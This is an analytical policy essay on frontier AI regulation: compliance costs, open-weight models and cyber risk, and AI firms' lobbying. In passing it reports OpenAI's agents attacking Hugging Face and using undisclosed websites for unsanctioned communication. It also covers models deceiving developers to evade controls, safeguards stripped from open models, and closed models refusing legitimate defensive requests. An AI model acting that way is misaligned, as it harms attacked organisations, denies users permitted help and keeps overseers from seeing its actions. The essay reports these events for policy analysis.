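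The best evidence of what frontier rules cost is what companies already do. New York's legislators wrote into their amended law that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks standard practice, though not all of them disclosed enough. Those companies had therefore already paid much of the cost of complying. Anthropic's contract with Accenture, at $200 million a year, is 200 times New York's maximum fine for a first violation. An audit under the Illinois law should cost much less than that contract, since the auditor checks documents and procedures and doesn't have to test the models.

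The fees that Illinois and New York charge could matter more to a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue. Each large developer pays a "pro rata" share of the regulator's costs, but the laws don't specify how to calculate the shares. Suppose a regulator costs $10 million a year and covers five companies with $100 billion in revenue each and one with $500 million. The smallest company would pay about $1.7 million if the costs were split equally, but about $10,000 if they were divided by revenue. The way officials divide the costs could therefore affect a new competitor more than most of the debate about Anthropic's motives does.

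### The first year of SB 53

California's law has been in force for eleven months, but the state's first summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027. New York's will follow from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

The year's best-known incident, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, suggests that those summaries may be short. Under the state laws, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm only if it reaches the catastrophic level. The attack caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm. The laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could probably have argued that it owed California no report. It disclosed the attack anyway, but another company might not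 have.

The FRONTIER Act would drop the injury requirement and make every loss of control reportable. This would cost companies a little more, and it would have given officials a much clearer duty to cite after the Hugging Face attack.

The published frameworks may also not describe what companies actually do. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic wrote one document for California and works from another, the law has produced paperwork but little information, and complying with it was cheap.

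SB 53 doesn't seem to have kept new developers out of the market. New developers such as Thinking Machines released strong models throughout 2026. This is weak evidence in the law's favour, because a company that young probably has less than $500 million in revenue, so the law would hardly affect it.

### Whom the present rules could entrench

The state laws could hardly entrench large firms, because their light duties cost too little to keep small developers out of the market and their full duties apply only to companies large enough to afford a few million dollars. The fines are flat, but a $1 million fine is only 0.2 percent of revenue even for a company that has just reached $500 million.

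Illinois requires only large developers to have a yearly audit and publish the results. As happened after the GDPR, cautious customers may prefer big suppliers, in this case because they have audit reports to show. A small developer could pay for an audit voluntarily, but it would then lose the savings from being exempt.

The EU AI Act is more likely to burden smaller companies because it has no revenue test. Its maximum fine can also take a larger share of their revenue. A company with €50 million in revenue could in theory face a €15 million fine, or 30 percent of its revenue, whereas the limit for a very large company is 3 percent. The Commission is unlikely to go that far because its fines must be proportionate, but the company's investors may still worry about it. It is not yet known whether the paperwork itself keeps any company out of the European market.

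The FRONTIER Act's middle tier would include some companies that are still trying to catch up. A company that has spent $1 billion over three years averages about $333 million a year. If the framework, the audit and the staff to manage them cost $20 million a year, that would be 6 percent of its development budget. This is a handicap, though a modest one for a company that can raise $1 billion. Fines could cost more, since a dispute over a single document at $1 million a day would add up to $30 million in a month.

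### If developers needed approval

An approval regime would change most of these answers, partly because developers would lose sales while they wait. Suppose a model can earn $600 million in the six months before something better replaces it. If its developer has to wait 60 days for approval and its rivals don't, the developer loses about a third of that, or $200 million, which is ten times the hypothetical $20 million compliance programme. A developer whose model would earn $6 million also loses about a third. Delay therefore costs roughly the same share of sales at any size, and small companies suffer more only because they are less able to wait.

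Stricter rules would also make it harder to justify exempting small companies, because a dangerous model from a startup could cause harm, while a missing safety framework probably doesn't. A regulator would have to either exempt small companies and leave some dangerous models unchecked, or cover them and make it harder to enter the market. Regulators don't face this choice now only because present laws require so little.

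The threshold would also matter more. Under the state laws, a company with little revenue that crosses 10^26 operations has to write a short report. If crossing the line meant a wait of several months, many developers would stop just below it and turn to the methods Ansari describes, which improve a model without more training. They would probably still build very capable models, and the regulator would see fewer of them.

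Inspectors are also in short supply. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, expects the FRONTIER Act's market for private verifiers to take years to set up. Under the bill, a shortage would mostly delay assessments, because a developer could release a model without a verifier's consent. If the law required consent, the shortage would delay the releases too, and companies that already had verifiers working inside them would be first in line.

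## Whether regulation shuts out open development

A company with enough money can pay for audits and wait through a required delay, but a developer that publishes its weights may face duties it can't meet at any price, because other people have copies of the model and can do what they like with them.

"Open source" usually means less in AI than in ordinary software, because developers mostly publish a model's finished weights but not its training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases for a September 2026 report, and none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The reach of a legal exemption for "open source" models therefore depends heavily on how the law defines the term.

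### Which duties an open developer can meet

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can watch for misuse, filter dangerous requests, ban customers, fix safeguards that people bypass, and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends all these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily.

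| Duty | Developer that keeps its weights | Developer that publishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Test before release | Yes | Yes |
| Report incidents inside the lab | Yes | Yes |
| Undergo an outside audit | Yes | Yes, if it can pay |
| Report misuse after release | Yes, from its own records | Only what other people tell it |
| Ban a dangerous user | Yes | Only on its own service |
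| Keep safeguards working | Mostly | No |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | It can stop offering downloads but can't recall copies |

An open developer has to test its model with the safeguards off, because attackers can remove them. With some models this makes little difference. When the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 hacking and biology tasks that could serve good or bad ends, it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but complied when the testers asked again.

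Requiring government approval doesn't always rule out open development, because a regulator could test a model once, before release, and then let anyone download it. A column in Townhall argues that such a requirement makes open development impossible, since open development depends on having no central gatekeeper. That argument holds for a regulator that expects to change its decision later, because an open developer can't carry out an order to suspend a model that people have already copied.

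Companies that host open models may be able to carry out some of the developer's regulatory duties. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup for running it has at least 64 specialised chips. Most people who want to use such a model will therefore go through a hosting company, which can monitor and ban customers much as a closed developer does. Smaller open models run on a single chip, so people can use them without a hosting company.

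### The case for open models

Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that governments should promote open models and leave their developers alone. Both work for a16z, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm. The firm invests in startups that build on open models and has backed Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which release them. One of the experts Ramaswamy and Perault quote now works for Black Forest Labs. Because a16z would profit from the policies they recommend, their factual claims need checking.

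Advocates of open models are mostly right about cheap entry. They cite research estimating that customers would have paid over 70 percent less on average, and saved $25 billion in total, if they had switched from closed to open models in 2025. Some of those customers presumably had reasons for paying more, and Mozilla found that 73 percent of large businesses use closed models while 57 percent use open ones. Open models also lower prices for people who never use them. Processing a million tokens with a model as good as GPT-4 cost about $20 three years ago and costs about $0.40 now. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that Mozilla, which also advocates for open models, attributes much of the fall to them.

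The claim about outside scrutiny is weaker. Ramaswamy and Perault quote Eric Raymond's maxim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", but Raymond was talking about source code, which people can read. Nobody can find a flaw in a model by reading its billions of weights. But researchers do learn things from weights that they can't learn by sending a model questions, and AISI says that some of its own safety research requires access to them.

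Open weights also make customers less dependent on a few suppliers. A company that runs its own copy of a model can keep its data in-house, and no supplier can change or retire that copy. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* notes that when Anthropic retired two Claude models in June 2026, every application built on them had to switch or stop working. When the Commerce Department froze Anthropic's newest models the same month, a company running its own copy of an open model could have kept using it as usual.

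Open models can also help defenders, as Hugging Face found during the attack by OpenAI's agents. The company asked closed American frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, apparently because defending a network looks much like attacking one. Hugging Face used GLM, an open Chinese model, instead, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Approved-access programmes might have solved this, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

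### The case for limits

The strongest reason to limit open releases is that they cannot be undone. A closed developer that discovers after release that its model helps people attack hospitals can switch the model off, but an open developer cannot disable the copies others have downloaded. Waiting is therefore more valuable for an open release than for a closed one. A developer can wait and still be open by selling access first and publishing the weights later. Moonshot, for example, announced Kimi K3 before releasing its weights. According to RedMonk, these delays have been getting longer, though increasingly for commercial reasons rather than safety checks.

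The benefits to attackers are easiest to see in hacking. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports results from the testing company Vals, which had AI models try to break into simulated company networks. An OpenAI model that only approved customers can use met about 81 percent of the goals, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73 percent. In the harder scenario, getting from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI. The head of Vals pointed out that low prices also help companies test their own defences.

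Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested a more specific danger. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's public code before the update reaches users. In the meantime, an attacker can study a fix to work out what was wrong. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. A closed developer could at least watch for customers doing this and cut them off.

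ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining open models for intelligence work instead of building their own. Some advocates of open models are also uneasy about cyber risks. Nathan Lambert, who promotes American open models, wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that AI's cyber risks had started to materialise, after a run of serious software flaws in October. He also saw the strain on the people fixing the flaws as a sign that the system was working.

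Ramaswamy and Perault would punish whoever misuses a model and protect open developers from liability for what others do with it. This makes sense for a fraudster in Ohio, but it does little about Russian intelligence officers. It also leaves victims uncompensated when the culprit is out of reach.

### Marginal risk

Both cases depend on a model's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used this idea in a review of open weights for President Biden. It recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them.

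Suppose criminals could break into 1,000 companies a month with ordinary tools, 1,150 with an existing open model, and 1,200 with a new one. The new model's marginal risk would be 50 break-ins a month. Comparing it only with ordinary tools would overstate that risk as 200.

Judging each release only by the harm it adds has a weakness that supporters of the approach rarely mention. If ten models come out one after another and each leads to 50 more company break-ins a month, no single release looks worth stopping, even though together they add 500. A regulator could avoid this by measuring every model against the same fixed starting point. But blocking the tenth model would still prevent only 50 break-ins a month, because the other nine would remain available.

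In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). The attackers were using automated hacking software, originally built for testing defences, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to closed models. Presumably, some attackers would turn to the resellers if open models disappeared, and to open models if the police shut down the resellers. Each source can therefore have a low marginal risk while the two together do a lot of harm. Closed models aren't a safe baseline either, since Axios's *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell models with their safeguards already broken.

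The NCSC's findings also support the view that the risk is exaggerated. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses attackers used were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The AI tools made attackers faster and more persistent at a lower cost. However, a criminal who can cheaply search a thousand companies for known weaknesses will do more harm than one who can search only ten.

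Hacking may also be a poor guide to other dangers. People who doubt that open models will lead to biological or nuclear weapons say that the practical obstacles to making such a weapon are far greater than those to attacking software. If so, a model's advice adds less to the risk of an attack with these weapons, but a single successful attack would do much more harm than a successful hack.

### How far behind open models are

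The gap between open and closed models matters for marginal risk because it determines how long the strongest abilities stay behind a company's safeguards.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index of general ability. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used a different index, from Epoch AI, and averaged the lag since January.

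Two groups measured hacking ability separately. AISI used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, including one with a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities.

| Measured by | Ability | Leading open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese | 3 months |
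| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 6 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Average of several | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, Chinese | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3, Chinese | 6 to 7 months |

Open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general, which is reassuring because hacking accounts for most of the demonstrated harm. The gap AISI measured was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and was shrinking. It is unclear whether it has shrunk since, because the October figure comes from a different test.

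These gaps are between open models and closed ones that the public can use. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap is also larger for people without a data centre. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year.

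*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued that open models had caught up enough to make restrictions on closed ones pointless. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out but was still significantly less capable than the strongest American closed models.

A gap of a few months helps if defenders use it to fix flaws. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with access to it can fix 150 a month. If an open model catches up after three months, attackers will find 550 unfixed flaws. If it takes six and a half months, they will find 25. It therefore matters a lot whether the gap is closer to three months or six, and the relevant figures are those for hacking. Organisations also have to install the fixes, which many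 do slowly.

Some evidence suggests that early access helps. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 13 big American companies in April. A post reproduced by Mediafax describes a study that compared them with 267 Chinese technology companies, which couldn't use it. Each of the 13 disclosed about 36 more flaws a month than expected, on a base of 29. When the researchers compared them with 26 large companies outside China instead, the gain fell from about 120 percent to about 40 percent. The 13 included Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, which already had ample security staff. Giving defenders a head start can therefore both protect the public and help incumbents.

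Open models may soon gain abilities that worry defenders much more. In December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a simulated company network, built to be hard to attack, in every completed run. A typical run with the newer model cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. If open models stay six or seven months behind, one might do the same by the middle of 2027. However, the test network had no human defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

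### How the rules treat open models

The EU AI Act partly exempts open models. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and instructions under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk, and their developers have the Act's extra duties whether or not they publish the weights.

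The EU AI Act's exemption for open models is less helpful than it sounds, because it waives documentation that open developers could write anyway. Tracking what a model does after release is much harder, and the Act requires it of the models for which open developers get no relief. A model like DeepSeek's R1, which was released under a permissive licence and probably took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, would benefit from the exemption. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict commercial use, such as the one Alibaba attached to the largest version of Qwen 3.8-Max.

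California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, caused the fiercest dispute over open models. Ramaswamy and Perault object that it would have required developers to protect a model against misuse and dangerous modification, and to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions back to it. Ben Brooks, then at the open-model company Stability AI, compared the second requirement to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write.

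By the time California's SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom, it required developers to be able to shut down only the copies of a model they controlled, and to make a model's actions traceable only as far as was reasonably possible. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using enough computation, would have become responsible for the new version. Critics who said the bill would shut out open development still had a point, because it also required reasonable care to keep a model, including versions modified by others, from causing catastrophic harm. An open developer can't stop others from removing its safeguards, so it could have complied only if its model was safe without them. Supporters could say this is the right test for a model nobody can withdraw. Newsom's veto message objected instead that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller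 ones might prove just as dangerous.

The laws that followed mostly require things an open developer can do. The frameworks, release reports and audits in California, New York and Illinois don't depend on controlling a model after release. California's law requires a company to describe its security for unreleased weights only. Ramaswamy and Perault complain that early drafts of New York's RAISE Act could have covered open developers anywhere in the world, because they can't tell whether somebody is using their models in New York. The final law has the same revenue threshold as California's, which removes most of the problem for small developers.

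Federal proposals could be harder on open models. If the commerce secretary suspended an open model under the FRONTIER Act, its developer could take down the download page, but other people's copies would keep working. Amodei's fifth principle, which ties safety and security standards to a model's capability, would also be hard to meet, because no open developer can yet guarantee safeguards that survive modification. Depending on how regulators wrote the standards, this could amount to a ban on open weights above a certain capability level. Amodei's principles apply to companies at or near the frontier, and a developer three months behind is arguably near it. A16z calls such rules "bans in disguise", though lawmakers may not intend to disguise anything. If models above that level are dangerous enough, a ban may be justified, but lawmakers should say openly that they are imposing one.

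### Where open models come from

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, is stronger than every American open model, so American rules on developers would do little to reduce the supply of strong open models. If Congress had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo's weights on 1 December, attackers could have used Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out four weeks earlier. By this reasoning, Ergo's marginal risk was close to zero on the day it came out, and a rule against it would mainly have sent American businesses to a Chinese model. Ramaswamy and Perault say that 80 percent of developers who build with open tools already use Chinese ones.

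The argument is weaker for an open model that leads the field, since no stronger one exists to replace it. The argument also assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best models. A Chinese state fund of about $8 billion supports several of them, but Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and Alibaba restricts its largest Qwen model.

American companies are moving in different directions. Meta, once the best-known American publisher of open weights, moved from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, while Amazon moved from closed models to open ones with Ergo. OpenAI has released gpt-oss and Google has released Gemma 4, both under a permissive licence. The Next Web reported that the French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. Ramaswamy and Perault think that hostile politicians discouraged American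 companies from publishing weights after 2022. That may be partly true, but Meta closed its newest models after the White House had endorsed open ones. According to RedMonk, the more basic difficulty is that training is expensive and open models often have no clear way to earn the money back. Nvidia can give models away because they help to sell chips, and Alibaba and Google can because they bring in cloud customers, but most startups can't.

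The US government has also considered acting against Chinese models directly. In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House accused Chinese companies of improper distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. It hinted at sanctions and at barring American companies from using Chinese models. A trade group for small startups objected, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicised the open letter against limits on open models. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but did a day later, and by that weekend 235 companies had signed, according to @IT.

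Banning businesses from using Chinese models would be a poor way to reduce the danger from hacking. Criminals would ignore the ban, so it would only stop the companies they attack from using the models. Hugging Face, for example, would have had to defend itself without GLM. The argument for keeping Chinese models out of government offices and power stations is better, since a developer can hide harmful behaviour in a model and publishing the weights doesn't reveal it. But that risk is a reason to restrict sensitive uses of any model, open or closed, whose developer the government doesn't trust.

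## What AI companies have lobbied for

The companies behind July's open letter were lobbying against limits on open models. Sacks and other critics accuse the leading AI developers of the opposite, asking for rules to keep rivals out, a claim that can be checked against those developers' lobbying record.

A company that wants regulation to protect it from competitors would probably push for binding rules that cost its rivals more than itself, while one that mainly fears regulation would probably try to block, weaken or delay binding rules, or have them replaced by promises.

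A company may support binding rules to keep out rivals, because it sincerely believes its product is dangerous, or to head off a stricter law. The details of its request are therefore better evidence of its motive than the request itself. For example, a company trying to keep out rivals has little reason to ask lawmakers to spare small firms or open models, which are among those rivals.

### Washington and Brussels, 2022 to 2023

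OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the Senate in May 2023 that the government license AI models above some level of capability. This is the best evidence for the theory that large AI companies want regulation to keep out competitors. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) notes that Google's chief executive also asked for more regulation, and that Altman wanted safety standards required by law because other developers might not adopt OpenAI's.

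But no licensing bill was close to passing in Washington. In Brussels, where lawmakers were drafting the AI Act, OpenAI had been asking for less regulation. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk," which would have brought much heavier duties. About a week after his Senate testimony, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he took this back within days.

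Google and Microsoft wanted the AI Act to regulate downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, rather than the model's developer. Neither theory quite covers this. The two companies were trying to escape a rule, but it would have applied instead to their customers, many of them small. A startup might be worse off under that rule than under a licensing law for frontier models, which would not apply to companies that only use the models.

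Challengers to the largest firms lobbied too. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cédric O, a former French official with a stake in the French developer Mistral, pushed for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the AI Act. According to LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026), the biggest tech companies and associations now declare a combined €73 million a year in EU lobbying budgets, more than their counterparts in finance or energy. That figure shows how much companies care about EU rules but not what they ask for.

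Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using policy to hold back competitors, and two of those three doubted it was happening. One thought AI developers hadn't yet made enough money from their products to want protection from competitors. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs $1 billion.

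The first of those reasons no longer holds, since Anthropic and OpenAI now have a great deal of business to protect. The second still holds for rivals at the frontier, but not for smaller developers. Seventeen opinions are also a small sample, and the experts were describing a period when the United States had no law on frontier AI to fight over.

### SB 1047

In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to California's SB 1047, a binding bill that could have passed. OpenAI argued that such rules belonged at the federal level, where nothing comparable was near passage. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked for exceptions for open models throughout the bill.

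OpenAI and Google's opposition to SB 1047 is weaker evidence against the moat theory than it looks. The bill left out models that cost less than $100 million to train, so large companies would have paid for compliance and gained little protection from startups. Still, it would have burdened Meta more, because an open developer can't control what others do with its models, so OpenAI and Google passed up a chance to burden a large rival.

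Anthropic asked California legislators to weaken SB 1047 by removing the state's power to punish a company before any harm had occurred and by dropping a planned new agency. Lawmakers accepted much of this, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company trying to keep out competitors would have wanted to keep the agency, since an agency that examines developers in advance can delay new entrants. Elon Musk, who owned a frontier AI developer, also supported the bill.

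Yew and Judge are more suspicious of Anthropic. They quote Amodei's letter on the bill, in which he called the immaturity of AI testing "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government much the same in 2023. Yew and Judge point out that companies present the science of testing as rigorous enough to support their own voluntary safety policies but too immature to write into law, and that both claims favour self-regulation. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters light a small controlled fire to stop a large one.

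They support the argument with company documents, not with evidence that it changed any particular law, and they accept that the safety measures may work. The argument fits OpenAI's behaviour in 2024 better than Anthropic's, because Anthropic went on to support a binding bill despite saying the science was young.

### The 2025 campaign against state laws

In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, what would happen if the United States required advance government approval, as Cruz said Europe did. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier he had recommended licences to the Senate. OpenAI had therefore turned against the kind of rule most likely to protect it from newcomers, even as it was growing much larger and had more to protect.

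OpenAI had also asked the White House in March 2025 for a federal framework that would override state AI laws. When the House passed a ten-year moratorium on such laws, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep it. Amodei opposed the moratorium in The New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That defeat for four of the richest companies in the world suggests that money alone doesn't get a company the AI policy it wants.

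Companies split again over SB 53, California's transparency law. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. The month before, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI could then have met the state's requirements through commitments it was already prepared to make.

Endorsing SB 53 also required little change from Anthropic, because the company already published a safety framework. A former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought large companies have a motive to support rules they already meet, since their competitors then have to catch up. But SB 53 doesn't require a framework from smaller developers, so only a few large companies had to catch up.

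### Money in elections

Some people in the industry have also spent money to influence who gets elected. A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) report in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that Andreessen's firm, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies" through super PACs.

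Anthropic put $20 million behind the other side. The two camps opposed each other in a New York congressional race in which Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future, the committee backed by Brockman and Andreessen's firm, had at one point spent $1.1 million on advertisements against Bores, while the committee Anthropic funded spent $450,000 supporting him. These figures come from Shitlist Pro's *The AI Safety Racket Goes Full Tammany Hall*, a satirical page that ridicules both camps, so they are only a rough guide.

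Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped pay for attacks on the sponsor of a frontier safety law in the same year that the company asked Congress for one, though he can give money as a private citizen and OpenAI can say that his donations aren't company policy. Anthropic's $20 million donation is better evidence that it wants binding rules than any of its essays, because it can't get the money back. The donation doesn't show why Anthropic wants them, since both a Baptist, Yandle's term for someone who supports a rule on moral grounds, and a bootlegger, his term for someone who profits from it, would have given to the same committee.

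Andreessen's side spends its money as the fear theory predicts, but it argues publicly that regulation helps big companies. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of capture accusations that serve the accuser's own interests. A post on the LessWrong forum uses the term *reverse regulatory capture* for an industry complaining about capture in order to stop regulation. Even if Andreessen's side is doing this, its accusation may still be true.

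### OpenAI asks for binding rules

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI said that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, asked Congress for national rules with testing standards, independent assessment, cybersecurity requirements and compulsory incident reports, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the request also included mandatory pre-release evaluations of models.

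OpenAI endorsed four California bills on the same day. Two created a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems. The other two concerned safeguards against AI-enabled biological threats and the protection of children who use chatbots. According to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of these bills. It attributed the change to the recent jump in its models' capabilities.

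Parts of OpenAI's request could protect it from competitors. It wanted the rules to depend on a model's capabilities rather than company size, so a small developer with a very capable model would have to comply. Requirements that a model must meet before release could also delay a newcomer. But OpenAI also said that the rules should apply only to the handful of companies building the most powerful models and shouldn't restrict open models. Open models are OpenAI's cheapest competition, so a company trying to get rid of competitors would probably not ask Congress to spare them.

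The timing suggests another explanation for OpenAI's support for regulation. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Reuters had just reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned communication. Newsom signed the two audit bills on the day OpenAI endorsed them, so the endorsement can hardly have helped them pass. Congress was also very unlikely to meet OpenAI's request to write and pass a frontier law before it adjourned in December.

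OpenAI may still have been sincere. An incident that embarrasses a company can also frighten it, and OpenAI's promise to support state laws until Congress acted was a real change from 2025. The events of the summer probably made the company more afraid of having no regulation than of being regulated, whether because of the danger or because of its reputation.

### The White House accord

Less than three weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

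1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how testing should be done. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

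A company that fears regulation would like this accord because it shows the public that something is happening, requires little beyond what the signatories were mostly doing already, and imposes no penalty on a company that breaks its promise. The accord would not help signatories keep competitors out of the market.

The accord could become more useful to its signatories later. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the text as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did that, six of the largest companies would have written the standards that everyone else had to meet. A smaller developer should ask for a seat at the meetings at this stage, but it would probably struggle to get one because companies joined the accord by White House invitation, not through a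 public rulemaking.

### Whose rules should override whose

Big technology companies have spent two years trying to replace the patchwork of state laws with a single federal standard. This fits the theory that they fear regulation better than the theory that they want it as a moat, since the patchwork already somewhat protects them from startups. They operate in every state, so any one state with a strict law can impose it on them.

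The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, has done much of this lobbying in public. Its president, Matt Schruers, praised the White House in March 2026 for proposing a "minimally burdensome national standard". In May the group asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but the governor signed it, Broadband Breakfast reports.

Under Section 9(b) of the original FRONTIER Act, developers would accept federal duties in exchange for states losing the power to add new ones on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In July, the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published praise from nine organisations, but the association was not among them. It may have disliked the federal duties even with the limits on states, or nobody may have asked it.

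On 19 November Trahan released a new outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-sponsor, hasn't agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. The change suits Anthropic, because Amodei wants federal law to be mostly a minimum that states can exceed. OpenAI has promised to support state laws until Congress acts, which leaves open what it will want afterwards. If the fear theory is right about OpenAI, it will ask Congress to override those laws as soon as a federal bill looks likely to pass.

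### Do large firms usually want regulation?

The theory that regulation protects large firms from competitors has better evidence in other industries. In 2009, when Congress debated giving the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco, the market leader, Philip Morris, supported the bill and smaller cigarette makers opposed it. Critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

In *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2024) looked for this pattern across the US economy. In their model, a rule that raises fixed costs drives the least profitable firms out of the market, and the remaining firms pick up their customers. A large firm gains if the profit from those customers exceeds its compliance costs. No firm in the model lobbies for a rule that only raises the cost of each unit sold.

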